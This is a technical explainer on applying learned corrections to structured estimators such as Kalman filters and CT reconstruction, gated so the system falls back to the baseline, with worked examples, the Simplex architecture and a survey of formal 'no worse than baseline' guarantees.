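# Learned corrections to structured estimators with a safe fallback to the baseline

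## The baseline, the correction and the gate

A structured estimator computes an unknown quantity from explicit equations, such as a physical model, a statistical formula or a numerical solver. The equations simplify the world, so some of the estimator's errors follow a pattern, and a machine-learning model trained on past cases can often predict and remove part of the error. But the model can also be badly wrong without any visible sign. One family of designs therefore keeps the structured estimator running and applies the learned model's correction to its answer only if the correction passes a test. Otherwise, the system returns the estimator's uncorrected answer.

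### Two structured estimators

A position filter tracks a moving object, such as a drone, from noisy measurements. The standard one, the Kalman filter, uses equations of motion to predict the object's position from the last estimate, and increases the uncertainty to allow for disturbances that the equations leave out. When a measurement arrives, the filter moves the prediction part of the way towards it. For a position along a line, that fraction is K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement noise, so a noisier measurement moves the estimate less. If the equations are nonlinear, the extended Kalman filter replaces them at each step with a straight-line approximation. According to *Schur-Neural KF* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the extended Kalman filter remains among the most widely used online estimators, though its accuracy can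 fall substantially when the model is wrong or the approximation is poor.

The other case is X-ray computed tomography (CT), which measures how much X-rays weaken along many lines through the body. Software then reconstructs an image from those readings. Filtered back projection is a formula that filters the readings and spreads each one back along the line it came from. Using fewer viewing angles reduces the patient's radiation dose proportionally, but with few angles the formula leaves artefacts, so there is a strong reason to repair the image in software. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Network for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, Jin, McCann and colleagues (2016) did this by placing a neural network after the formula, for scans with as few as 50 views. They trained it using full-view reconstructions in place of the true images. The network had a direct link from its input to its output, so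 it had to learn only the difference between the few-view and full-view images.

### The notation, and one case followed through

Let x be everything the estimator receives and y the true value. The *baseline estimator* is the structured method, and b(x) is its answer. The *prediction residual* is y − b(x), the amount by which the baseline misses. The *learned correction* r(x) is the output of a model that engineers have trained to predict this residual, on past cases where they know y. The *gate* G(x) is the rule that decides whether the correction counts: 1 for use, 0 for refusal. The system returns

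b(x) + G(x) r(x)

and when G(x) = 0 this is just b(x), which is the *fallback*. In the scanner case b(x) is the image from filtered back projection and r(x) is the pattern of differences that the network adds to it. Jin and colleagues had no gate, so G(x) was 1 for every scan.

The word "residual" has a second meaning that is easily confused with the first. Filter engineers use it for the gap between a measurement and the value the prediction implied. This gap is an *equation residual*, a measure of how far an answer is from matching the measurements or satisfying known equations. It can be computed while the estimator is in use, but the prediction residual cannot, because the true value is not known then.

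Suppose a drone's filter predicts a position of 100 metres along a track, with variance 4, and a measurement of 106 metres arrives with variance 12.

1. The baseline runs. K is 4/16, or 0.25, so b(x) = 101.5 metres.
2. A network that takes in the recent measurements and steering commands proposes r(x) = +2 metres.
3. The gate applies its test. Take a crude one that refuses any change above 3.5 metres, about twice the filter's own stated standard deviation after the update. The proposal passes, and G(x) = 1.
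4. The system returns 103.5 metres.

If the drone is at 103 metres, the correction has reduced the error from 1.5 metres to 0.5. The *loss change*, written Δ, is the loss of the corrected answer minus the loss of the baseline answer on the same case. Here Δ is −1 metre; a positive Δ would mean that the correction made the answer worse. Suppose a gust unlike anything in the training data then causes the network to output a correction of +9 metres from the same baseline. The gate rejects the correction and outputs the baseline of 101.5 metres. If the drone is at 101 metres, the correction would have increased the error from 0.5 metres to 9.5. If the drone is at 110 metres, however, rejecting the correction leaves an error of 8.5 metres instead of 0.5. A gate protects against bad corrections but also rejects some good ones, and it has to decide without knowing Δ.

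### Why a good average may not be enough

Suppose a correction reduces the error by 1 metre in 95 of 100 cases and increases it by 10 metres in the other 5. The average Δ is −0.45 metres, because the many small gains outweigh the few large losses. If the harm from an error is proportional to its size, there is little reason to refuse the correction. But a drone with 5 metres of clearance gains nothing from being 1 metre more accurate in open air, and it may crash in any of the five cases where the error grows by 10 metres.

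Bad outputs from a learned method matter more when they look plausible, as they often do in medical imaging. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows a CT image sharpened by a learned method, in which one continuous loop of bowel has become two and a plaque-like structure has appeared. Both look like anatomy, and the errors are evident only when the image is compared with a normal-resolution scan of the same patient. Scores computed over the whole image, such as root-mean-square error, do not track whether small, important features survive, because the accurate rest of the image dominates the score. Learned methods can also remove real features. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces a knee MRI from which the learned reconstruction removed evidence of a torn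 meniscus.

Comparing the reconstructed image with the scanner's raw readings does not always help either. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) added small details, such as blood vessels, to real images in ways that barely changed the simulated readings. Reconstructions from those readings generally resembled the image without the detail. So two different bodies can produce nearly the same data, and any clear difference between their reconstructions has to come from what the network learned elsewhere.

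### What trusting the baseline means

The baseline is useful because people understand its errors well, though these may be large. Its assumptions are written down, so an engineer can ask whether they hold in a given case, and it usually has a history of use. Its failures are also recognisable. Kc and colleagues point out that clinicians can often identify conventional artefacts, such as streaks or the shadow of an implant, as imaging errors.

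None of this makes the baseline accurate. On a drone benchmark in *Learned Memory Attenuation in Sage-Husa Kalman Filters for Robust UAV State Estimation* (2026), the extended Kalman filter treated degraded measurements as good ones, and its position error reached 0.68 metres. When the external measurements were cut off, it drifted by 3.2 metres. A filter with a learned rule for discounting measurements kept the errors to 0.13 and 0.46 metres. A gate that rejected the learned correction in the second test would have made the estimate about 2.8 metres worse while working as designed. Structured methods can also invent detail. Kc and colleagues detected false structures in the output of a conventional reconstruction method as well as in that of learned ones.

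A baseline offers protection because of its written assumptions and record of use, not because it is the baseline. Some robot controllers also add a correction to a baseline, but their baseline is itself a learned policy. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026), for instance, adds a bounded correction to a frozen neural policy. Falling back then leaves the robot under the control of another network, with whatever unexamined errors that network has.

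### Origins in optimisation and control

The accept-or-refuse test is an old technique in numerical optimisation. The standard method for fitting a curve by least squares replaces the curve with a linear approximation around the current guess and moves to the point where the approximation fits best. Levenberg (1944), in *A Method for the Solution of Certain Non-Linear Problems in Least Squares*, observed that this step can be so long that the approximation becomes inaccurate and the fit gets worse. He added a penalty on the length of the step and proved that, unless the starting guess is already a stationary point, a heavy enough penalty always gives a step that improves the true fit.

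Yuan (2015), in *Recent advances in trust region algorithms*, traces to Levenberg the methods that now carry an explicit test. A trust-region algorithm computes a trial step from an approximate model and then forms the ratio

ρ = (actual reduction in the objective) / (reduction the model predicted).

The textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods* gives a version of the algorithm that takes the step only if ρ exceeds a threshold, set from 0 up to 1/4, and otherwise stays at the current point. If ρ is below 1/4, the algorithm also cuts the permitted step length to a quarter for the next attempt. The current point corresponds to b(x), the trial step to r(x), and the threshold test to the gate. The optimiser can compute Δ by evaluating its objective at both points, but an estimator cannot, because its loss depends on y. Every gate for a learned correction therefore relies on some substitute for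 this comparison.

The other precursor is the Simplex architecture, from control engineering. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed it in the 1990s to help factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the design. A complex new controller runs the plant, with a simple, safe one as a backup, and a monitor switches control to the backup if the plant starts to leave its safe range. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control program and inserted any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that performance "can only be improved but not degraded."

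The monitor in such a system rejects any command that would take the system outside its stability margin. Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that this is a weaker test than judging whether each command is correct, which may be impossible. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which by then had been in service for over 25 years. A backup can be even simpler, such as the preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre in Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses as an example.

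Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply the scheme to neural networks, which they class as untrustworthy by definition. They also stress that switching too late may leave the system in a state from which the simple controller cannot recover. A scan does not have this problem, because discarding r(x) leaves b(x) unchanged. A position filter is more like the pendulum, because an accepted correction may affect the next prediction. Falling back to the uncorrected baseline then requires a second copy of the filter that has never received a correction.

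The Simplex pattern also applies to estimators, where the gate protects accuracy instead of safety. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, presents the pattern as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

### How it differs from abstaining, averaging and replacing

A system with a fallback always answers, whereas one that abstains returns no answer or passes the case to a person when it is unsure. In Sha's sorting example of a fallback, a fast program that nobody has managed to verify sorts a list. A verified wrapper prevents the program from adding, deleting or altering items, then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow but proven BubbleSort takes over, so the user still gets a sorted list. A drone in flight needs a position every fraction of a second, so it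 can hardly abstain. Abstaining may be better for a radiologist if the few-view image is too poor to read with or without the network. A design can also combine abstaining with a fallback.

Averaging several models lets each of them affect every answer. If the drone's system had averaged its baseline with the corrected answer, the bad 9-metre proposal would have moved the output by 4.5 metres. Majority voting has a related weakness, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi call the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the voters changes nothing, while upgrading a majority makes the system fail if the new version has a bug. Averaging works well when the members are about equally good and their errors are unrelated. The fallback design instead assumes that one member is better understood than the other and gives it a special position. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides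 on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, Foo attributes reliability to the simple, dependable core rather than to the degree of diversity.

Replacing the baseline means using the learned answer every time. This avoids rejecting good corrections, and it may well be the right choice where errors do little harm. In the scanner case it would save little computation, because the network needs the baseline image as its input and that image is also the fallback.

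### Four ways to decide

Designers have found four broad ways to set G(x), and each supports a different kind of guarantee.

The gate can check the answer itself. Sha's sorting program does this, since checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. For an estimator, the check can use an equation residual or a *certificate*, which is a computable upper bound on the answer's error that holds under stated assumptions. The check can miss errors it doesn't measure. For example, the pasted blood vessels would pass a comparison with the readings.

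The designer can test the correction on held-out data by keeping some labelled cases out of training and computing Δ on each of them. The designer then adopts the correction only if the corrected estimator outperforms the baseline across these cases by more than chance would explain. This decision applies to the correction as a whole, so G is the same for every new case.

The gate can use a calibrated rule to decide case by case. Each new case gets a score, such as the model's uncertainty estimate, and the gate accepts the correction if the score falls on the right side of a cut-off. Labelled cases are used to set the cut-off so that the rate of harmful corrections stays within a *harm budget* α, the maximum the design allows.

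The gate can give the correction a partial weight, with G(x) taking any value between 0 and 1. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) describes the ordinary Simplex switch as exchanging weights of 1 and 0 between two controllers. It then allows intermediate weights, partly to avoid a sudden jump from one to the other. A weight of 0.25 on the proposed 9-metre correction for the drone would still move the answer by 2.25 metres. The move would be in the right direction if the drone is at 110 metres and in the wrong one if it is at 101.

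## What "no worse than the baseline" can mean

Designers use "no worse than the baseline" for promises that range from one about every answer to one about only the average answer of a system built from unlimited data. Most of these promises concern the loss change Δ on cases where the gate lets the correction through.

### Only admitted cases count

Write ℓ(a, y) for the loss of answer a when the true value is y. Refusing a correction leaves the baseline's loss unchanged and admitting it adds Δ, so the gated system's loss on any one case is

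ℓ(b(x) + G(x) r(x), y) = ℓ(b(x), y) + G(x) Δ.

Subtract the baseline's loss from both sides and average over cases, writing E for the average and P for a probability:

E[loss of the gated system] − E[loss of the baseline] = E[G Δ] = P(G = 1) × E[Δ | G = 1].

Refused cases add nothing to this sum, however bad the correction would have been there. Whether the correction is safe therefore depends on its effect on the cases the gate accepts, which can be harmful even if the correction helps on average over all cases, or the reverse.

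The identity holds only if the gate applies the correction fully or not at all. If the gate gives the correction a partial weight and the loss is convex, as absolute and squared error are, E[G Δ] is only an upper bound on the difference. The fallback must also return exactly what the baseline would have returned on its own. For a position filter, this means using the output of the separate copy that never receives corrections.

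*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives a version for answers that are either right or wrong. Let e be the share of baseline answers that are wrong, s the share of wrong answers that the system catches and repairs, and h the share of right answers that it breaks. The error rate then changes by −e s + (1 − e) h. Suppose s is 50% and h is 2%. If the baseline is wrong 20% of the time, the error rate falls to 11.6%. If the baseline is wrong only 2% of the time, the same correction and gate raise the error rate to almost 3%, because nearly all the answers are already right and the system breaks more of them than it repairs wrong ones. The paper reports this effect for frontier language models, which became slightly less accurate on physical constants after correction.

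### The choice of loss can reverse the verdict

For example, the baseline might be off by 2 in each of four cases, and the correction might remove the error in three and triple it in the fourth.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline error | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrected error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Δ in absolute error | −2 | −2 | −2 | +4 | −0.5 |
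| Δ in squared error | −4 | −4 | −4 | +32 | +5 |

Without a gate, the correction lowers the mean absolute error from 2 to 1.5 but raises the mean squared error from 4 to 9, so it looks worthwhile by the first measure and harmful by the second. Absolute error suits uses where the harm grows in proportion to the size of the error, and squared error suits uses where one large error does far more harm than several small ones. A designer who chooses the loss after seeing the results can therefore reach either conclusion.

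A gate that refuses the correction only in case 4 brings both errors below the baseline's, with a mean absolute error of 0.5 and a mean squared error of 1. But a gate that refuses it only in case 1 gives a mean absolute error of 2, the same as the baseline, and a mean squared error of 10, which is worse than with no gate.

Counting harmed cases avoids part of the problem. Case 4 is the only one with a positive Δ under either loss, or under any other loss that grows with the size of the error. But the count doesn't measure how large the harm is.

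### The guarantees, from strongest to weakest

The order below is approximate, since some of these guarantees do not imply one another in either direction.

*No worse on every case* means

G(x) Δ ≤ 0 for every x and every y that can occur with it.

The gate has access to x but not y, so an estimator can rarely meet this guarantee. For a position along a line, a positive correction reduces the absolute error only if the true position lies above b(x) + r(x)/2. In the earlier drone example, the baseline was 101.5 metres and the correction was +2, so the correction helps only if the drone was beyond 102.5 metres. The gate cannot establish this when the filter's standard deviation is about 1.7 metres. The guarantee is realistic where a program can verify an answer completely, as with a sorted list, or where a certificate shows that the corrected error must be smaller than the baseline's. Even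 then, a gate that rejects every correction also satisfies it.

*No worse in expected loss* means

E[G Δ] ≤ 0.

Individual cases, and whole groups of them, may still get much worse. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of an intervention that benefits 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Anyone maximising the average would apply it to everybody. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, fitted a learned correction to a fixed forecasting model. The correction improved accuracy by 7.5% on one standard data set and reduced it by 5.2% on another. An average over both would show a gain despite the loss on the second.

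*No worse with high probability* takes account of the fact that engineers build the gate from a finite data set D, and that another data set would have produced another gate:

P(E[G Δ | D] ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over data sets, not over cases. With δ = 5%, one build in twenty may be worse than the baseline on average. The guarantee does not limit how much worse, and everyone who uses that build is affected. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) estimates this failure rate in simulations by reporting how often each method returns a decision rule worse than the baseline.

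*No worse up to an additive cost* means

E[loss of the gated system] ≤ E[loss of the baseline] + ε.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy for choosing actions. A standard goal is safe policy improvement, which requires that, with high probability, the learned policy performs no worse than the baseline by more than a permitted loss. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes the designer as choosing both the permitted loss and the confidence level. In practice, the paper says, users often fix how much data a departure from the baseline requires and then calculate the permitted loss, instead of choosing it in advance.

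An additive term weakens the guarantee most when the baseline's error is small. If the baseline's mean error is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, the system's mean error can be 0.03, three times the baseline's, and still meet the guarantee. Zhou (2026), in *Black-Box Assisted Regression*, proves a bound of this type for a system that uses held-out data to choose between baseline and corrected answers. The added term shrinks as the amount of held-out data grows. Zhou describes the bound as protection, "up to validation cost", against negative transfer, meaning a result worse than the baseline alone.

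For a stream of forecasts, the additive term is a regret bound, which limits how far a combination's accumulated loss can exceed that of the best single method in hindsight. Kim and colleagues give such a bound for a weighted combination of the fixed forecaster and two corrections. They also report that the worst deterioration across 28 pairings of data set and forecaster was 0.15%, and they note that this figure is a measurement and does not follow from the bound.

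*An error bound no worse than the baseline's bound* compares limits on errors instead of the errors themselves. If B₀(x) is a proven upper bound on the baseline's error and B₁(x) one on the system's error, the guarantee is

B₁(x) ≤ B₀(x).

Suppose the baseline in the four-case example has an error bound of 8 and the corrected answer has a bound of 7. The bound is lower in every case, but the error in case 4 still rises from 2 to 6. The lower bound helps someone who has to plan for the worst, such as an operator who must keep a drone at least that far from a wall, but it isn't evidence that the typical answer is better.

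*A limited rate of harmful corrections* means

P(G = 1 and Δ > τ) ≤ α,

where τ is an increase in loss small enough to tolerate and α is the harm budget. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities*, use this definition. Their system, GUARD, corrects a fixed model that has lost some of its inputs, such as a heart-trace classifier that receives only a few of its twelve leads. They set the gate's cut-off by conformal risk control, a calibration method that relies on exchangeability, the assumption that calibration cases and new cases could be reordered without changing their joint probability.

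The budget limits how often harm occurs but not how large it is, so average performance can still get worse. If 20% of cases improve by 1 metre and 5% deteriorate by 10, a 5% budget is met while the mean error rises by 0.3 metres. Pham Cong and colleagues found that, with few labelled cases, GUARD slightly lowered accuracy on a sentiment-recognition benchmark although the average rate of harm stayed within budget. Meeting the budget also does not prove skill. Jin and Egami point out that treating each person at random with probability α would meet it.

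*No worse only as the sample grows* means

lim sup E[Gₙ Δ] ≤ 0 as n → ∞,

where Gₙ is the gate built from n labelled cases. For any particular n it promises nothing. Titles can obscure this: the theorem in *Covariate Adjustment Cannot Hurt* (2025), about using background data to sharpen estimates from experiments, shows only that the variance is asymptotically no worse. A cautious selection rule does not necessarily give more. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) considers how many answers a language model should generate before returning the best one. Its rule goes above a single answer only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement is positive, and its "no-harm guarantee" is still asymptotic.

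Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens before the limit for PPI++, a method for estimating an average from a few true labels and a great many machine-made ones. PPI++ gives the machine labels a weight, which it estimates from the true labels, and at a weight of zero it falls back to the plain average of the true labels. Its developers wrote that its confidence intervals "always improve on classical intervals". Let ρ be the correlation between the two kinds of label. For Gaussian data and unlimited machine labels, the variance of the estimate divided by the variance of the plain average is

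1 − ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1).

The term −ρ² is the reduction in variance from the machine labels, and the last term is the variance added by estimating the weight. The ratio is below 1 only if ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2), the threshold that Mani and colleagues report. With 27 true labels, the correlation has to be above 0.2, and at a correlation of 0.1 the method makes the variance about 3% larger than it would be without the machine labels. The last term vanishes as n grows, so the asymptotic claim is correct, but people use such methods because they have few true labels.

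### Joint and conditional harm

A harm budget usually applies to the joint rate, the share of all cases in which the gate admits a correction and the correction does harm. Someone looking at a corrected answer needs the conditional rate, the share of admitted corrections that do harm:

P(harm | admitted) = P(harm and admitted) / P(admitted).

If the gate admits 10% of cases and the joint rate is 5%, half of the admitted corrections do harm. If it admits only 5% and the joint rate is still 5%, every admitted correction does harm, yet the system meets a 5% budget. A stricter gate lowers the joint rate even if the corrections it admits are no more trustworthy.

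The gap is large in practice. Pham Cong and colleagues set a joint budget of 20% and kept the average within it on every benchmark, yet between 17% and 32% of the corrections that GUARD applied raised the loss beyond the tolerance. GUARD's corrections still helped on balance, turning a wrong decision into a right one in 3.0% to 23.8% of cases and a right decision into a wrong one in 1.3% to 6.4%. Some conditional harm is unavoidable when the inputs are ambiguous. If the same heart trace can come from a sick or a healthy patient, moving the prediction towards the more likely diagnosis makes it worse for patients with the other diagnosis.

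Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend the joint measure when the total budget for damage is fixed, because a joint rate of α over m cases limits the expected total to αm. They recommend the measure per admitted case when only low-risk cases should get through. By that standard, a company that pays for errors across a whole fleet of drones could use the joint rate, but a radiologist who sees a scan marked "corrected" would need the rate per admitted case.

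Conditional harm is harder to control because its denominator, the number of admitted cases, is random. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives this as the reason many methods certify an average over all cases instead.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

All these definitions of harm compare the corrected answer with the one the baseline would have given. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a statistical measure and showed why averages cannot replace it.

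Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive with it too. Half of the 20% killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10% of patients, while treatment 1 harms no one. They prove that the change in expected outcome always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which here is 30% − 0% for treatment 1 and 40% − 10% for treatment 2.

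E[G Δ] can likewise be written as the average increase in loss from admitted corrections minus the average decrease. In the ungated four-case example, the harm is 4/4 = 1 and the benefit is 6/4 = 1.5 in absolute error. A designer who dislikes harm more than missed benefit can give the first term extra weight. Neither term includes good corrections that the gate refused, because returning the baseline always counts as harmless.

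A doctor can never observe both outcomes for the same patient, so Jin and Egami have to calibrate their method with observable proxies for harm. With an estimator, both b(x) and b(x) + r(x) are available on every case, so anyone who later learns y can calculate Δ exactly. This is no longer true once people or machines act on the estimate. For example, after a drone has steered by the corrected position, nobody can observe the flight it would have made using the baseline.

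Advice to human experts raises the same difficulty. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that gives an expert a shortlist of possible labels and requires the expert to choose from it. The software does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the label wrong with the shortlist. Straitouri and colleagues show how to estimate this harm from experts' unaided answers, by counting the cases where the expert was right but the shortlist would have left out the true label. The estimate assumes that a shorter list containing the true label never turns a right choice into a wrong one, and no experiment can verify this assumption. Under a weaker assumption that experiments can check, they obtain only upper and lower limits on the harm. In data from two studies with human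 participants, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

### When a gate leaves an engineering step no worse

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, applies the comparison to safety-critical engineering, where an AI system might draft a design file that engineers would otherwise produce by an established process. Tan asks when adding the AI system and a gate leaves a single step of the work at least as likely to meet its requirement. The analysis needs several conditions:

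- The requirement has a yes-or-no answer, and a missing output counts as a failure.
- The step recurs across a declared population of cases, so that the probabilities mean something.
- The gate admits at least some outputs and sends every refused case to the fallback.
- On the refused cases, the fallback meets the requirement as often as the established process would have done without the AI system.

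The last condition can fail when the fallback is a person. An engineer who has seen the rejected draft may copy its mistake. Having the engineer work independently before seeing the draft makes the condition more plausible but does not prove it.

Let q be the failure rate of the established process on the admitted cases. Among the admitted outputs, let η be the share that violate the written specification, γ the share that satisfy the specification but not the real requirement, and ω the share that violate the specification and meet the requirement anyway. The admitted outputs then fail the requirement at a rate of η − ω + γ, and the success rate of the step changes by

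P(G = 1) × (q − η − γ + ω).

This is E[G Δ] with the sign reversed and a loss of 1 for each failure. Because ω cannot be negative, the step is no worse whenever η + γ ≤ q.

The comparison has to use q, not the overall failure rate of the established process. Suppose engineers get 5% of all cases wrong but only 1% of the easy ones, and the gate admits only easy cases. If η is 2%, γ is 0.5% and ω is zero, the AI system fails on 2.5% of the admitted cases. That is two and a half times the engineers' failure rate on the same cases, so the gate has made the step worse, even though 2.5% is half the engineers' overall rate.

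A check that provably enforces the specification makes both η and ω zero. If the specification also captures the requirement perfectly, the gate cannot lower the success rate, however unreliable the AI system is. Tan stresses that approving a specification does not establish that it captures the requirement, since a mistranscribed threshold would pass every check.

A designer has to establish a statistical gate's η from data. Tan asks for a limit on the failure rate among admitted outputs and a minimum share of cases admitted, because a gate that admits nothing would satisfy a limit on the joint probability of admission and failure. The better the baseline, the more evidence a designer needs before replacing any of its answers, because η has to be smaller. In the simplest case, where the gate is fixed in advance, showing with 95% confidence that η is at most 1% takes 299 independent admitted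 cases with no violations. Showing that it is at most 0.1% takes 2,995.

Tan also ran a 17-step structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, in which an AI-generated design program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. This shows that engineers can operate such a gate, but Tan did not measure whether the step became more reliable. The formula applies to a single step rather than the whole workflow, because a later check may catch an error from an earlier step, and a correct calculation may receive wrong inputs.

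## Building a correction that starts from the baseline and can do limited damage

Limiting the harm a correction can do reduces the need for a gate to reject bad corrections. Designers can set limits through what the correction learns to predict, where its training starts, how large it can be, and which parts of the answer it can change. Some of these limits hold on every case, including cases unlike the training data. Calibrating a gate on past cases does not provide that guarantee. The limits also restrict how much the correction can help.

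### Training on the prediction residual

Training on the prediction residual means choosing the r that minimises the average of

(y − b(x) − r(x))²

over past cases. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the same final answer as predicting y directly. The best r(x) is the mean of y for that x, minus b(x), and adding b(x) back gives the mean of y. The difference appears when data are scarce. Engineers then usually add a penalty on large weights, which pulls a model of y towards an answer of zero but pulls a model of the residual towards b(x).

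*DynSSM* (2026) models how a vehicle moves. It predicts the next speed and turning rate from equations of motion, then uses a network to add a scaled correction for what the equations leave out, such as actuator delay or changes in the road surface.

If a correction of zero is among the options, the best-fitting r has a training error no higher than the baseline's. This guarantee does not extend to new cases, where r(x) can take any value.

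### Starting at zero

Most networks end in a linear layer, r(x) = W h(x) + a, where h(x) is the output of the earlier layers. If the engineer sets W and a to zero before training, then r(x) = 0 for every x and the untrained system returns exactly the baseline. If W and a started at random values, the system would return the baseline plus noise, which training would first have to remove.

The zero start doesn't block learning. For squared error, the gradient with respect to W on a single case is

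−2 (y − b(x) − r(x)) h(x),

which is nonzero whenever the answer misses and h(x) is not zero. The earlier layers get no gradient at the first step, because W multiplies it, but they start learning once W has moved. Setting every layer to zero would be a mistake: in a typical network h(x) would then stay at zero, and the network could learn only the constant a.

After long training, the starting point no longer limits r. The model in *Repairability of Inexact Solvers in Recursive State Estimation with Machine Learning* (Ji, Willsch and colleagues, 2026) keeps a related property after training. It corrects the gain K of a Kalman filter, which sets how far a measurement moves the estimate. With many measurements, finding K means solving a large system of equations, and a fast solver may stop early with an approximate answer. The model takes as input the residual of the equations at that approximate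 gain and has no constant term, so a gain that already satisfies the equations gets a correction of exactly zero.

### Capping the size

A common way to cap a correction is to pass the network's raw output f(x) through the tanh function, whose values always lie between −1 and 1:

r(x) = c tanh(f(x)).

No input can then produce a correction larger than c. The cap also works with a zero start, since tanh(0) = 0. The guarantee follows from the triangle inequality:

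|y − b(x) − r(x)| ≤ |y − b(x)| + |r(x)| ≤ |y − b(x)| + c.

The corrected answer's error never exceeds the baseline's error plus c. This limit requires no assumptions about the data or the training, so it holds under distribution shift and even when the network has learned nothing useful.

In the gust example, the baseline was 101.5 metres and the network proposed +9. Capping the correction at 3 metres gives 104.5. If the drone is at 101 metres, the error rises from 0.5 to 3.5 metres, which is the largest increase the cap allows. If the drone is at 110 metres, the error falls from 8.5 to 5.5, whereas the crude gate gave no improvement. By the same inequality, though, a capped correction can never reduce the error by more than c. A sensible cap can be chosen from the safety margin. With 5 metres of clearance and a baseline error that stays below 2 metres, c can be 3.

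The limit looks different under squared error, which can rise by as much as

2c |y − b(x)| + c².

A cap on the correction limits the increase in squared error least where the baseline is already poor. With a cap of 3 metres, the correction can raise squared error by up to 12 square metres if the baseline is off by 0.5 metres, and by up to 57 square metres if it is off by 8 metres.

Feeding corrections back into a filter also weakens the cap. Suppose each prediction starts from the last corrected position and K is constant. Every new measurement shrinks an earlier shift to 1 − K of its size, while the network may add another c. Compared with a copy that never receives corrections, the estimate can drift by up to

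c + (1 − K)c + (1 − K)²c + … = c/K.

For K = 0.25 and c = 3 metres, that is 12 metres.

When the answer has several components, the engineer has to decide what the cap applies to. *TacPilot* (2026) corrects the commands of a robot arm, which run from −1 to 1. It caps the correction to each of the six motion components at 0.25, an eighth of the range. It caps the gripper correction at 2, the whole range, so the correction can turn "fully open" into "fully closed". *CommitFlow* (2026), also for robots, builds each correction from 12 fixed perpendicular directions and caps the amount in each at c_max. The whole correction can reach √12 c_max, about 3.5 times the cap on each direction.

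### What a cap and a set of directions can repair

Ji and colleagues worked out exactly how much a correction can repair if it has a cap c and may move only in certain directions. Let e₁ be the size of the part of the gain's error that lies along the allowed directions, and e₂ the size of the part at right angles to them. The smallest error that any permitted correction can reach is ε, where

ε² = e₂² + max(e₁ − c, 0)².

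Suppose the filter can tolerate an error of 3, and e₁ = 5 and e₂ = 2. A cap of 4 can reduce the error to √5, about 2.2, which is within tolerance. A cap of 2 can reduce it only to √13, about 3.6, which is too large. If e₂ were 4, no cap could bring the error below 4, and only additional directions could help.

The formula shows that a good enough correction exists, but the trained model may not find it. Ji and colleagues therefore check every corrected gain and solve the equations directly if it fails the check. In a simulated power network, they counted the solver iterations needed to avoid this fallback in all 600 filter steps. The correction saved two to four iterations at each of the nine tolerances they tried. At three of these tolerances, it reduced the number needed from 10 to 7, from 7 to 4, and from 3 to 1. Here the correction did reduce the need for the fallback, though the comparison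 comes from one simulated run.

### Errors that no correction can remove

Even an uncapped correction that can move in any direction is limited by its inputs. Pham Cong and colleagues state this limit as a theorem about frozen models, in which engineers can change the output but not the model itself. Let m(x) be the model's prediction and π(x) the best prediction available from the same inputs. For squared error, π(x) is the mean of y given x. For cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, it is the true probability of each class given x. The *Bayes gap* is

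d(x) = m(x) − π(x).

According to the theorem, a correction that uses only x as input can remove only the expected loss that comes from this gap. If the gap is zero, no such correction lowers the expected loss.

For squared error the proof is short. Take any answer a that depends only on x. Since y − π(x) averages to zero for a given x, the cross term vanishes and

E[(y − a)² | x] = (a − π(x))² + Var(y | x).

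A correction changes a, so it can reduce the first term to zero, but it cannot reduce the variance, which does not depend on a. The full theorem covers convex, differentiable losses whose gradient, in suitable coordinates, is the prediction minus the observed label. It does not cover absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median instead of the mean.

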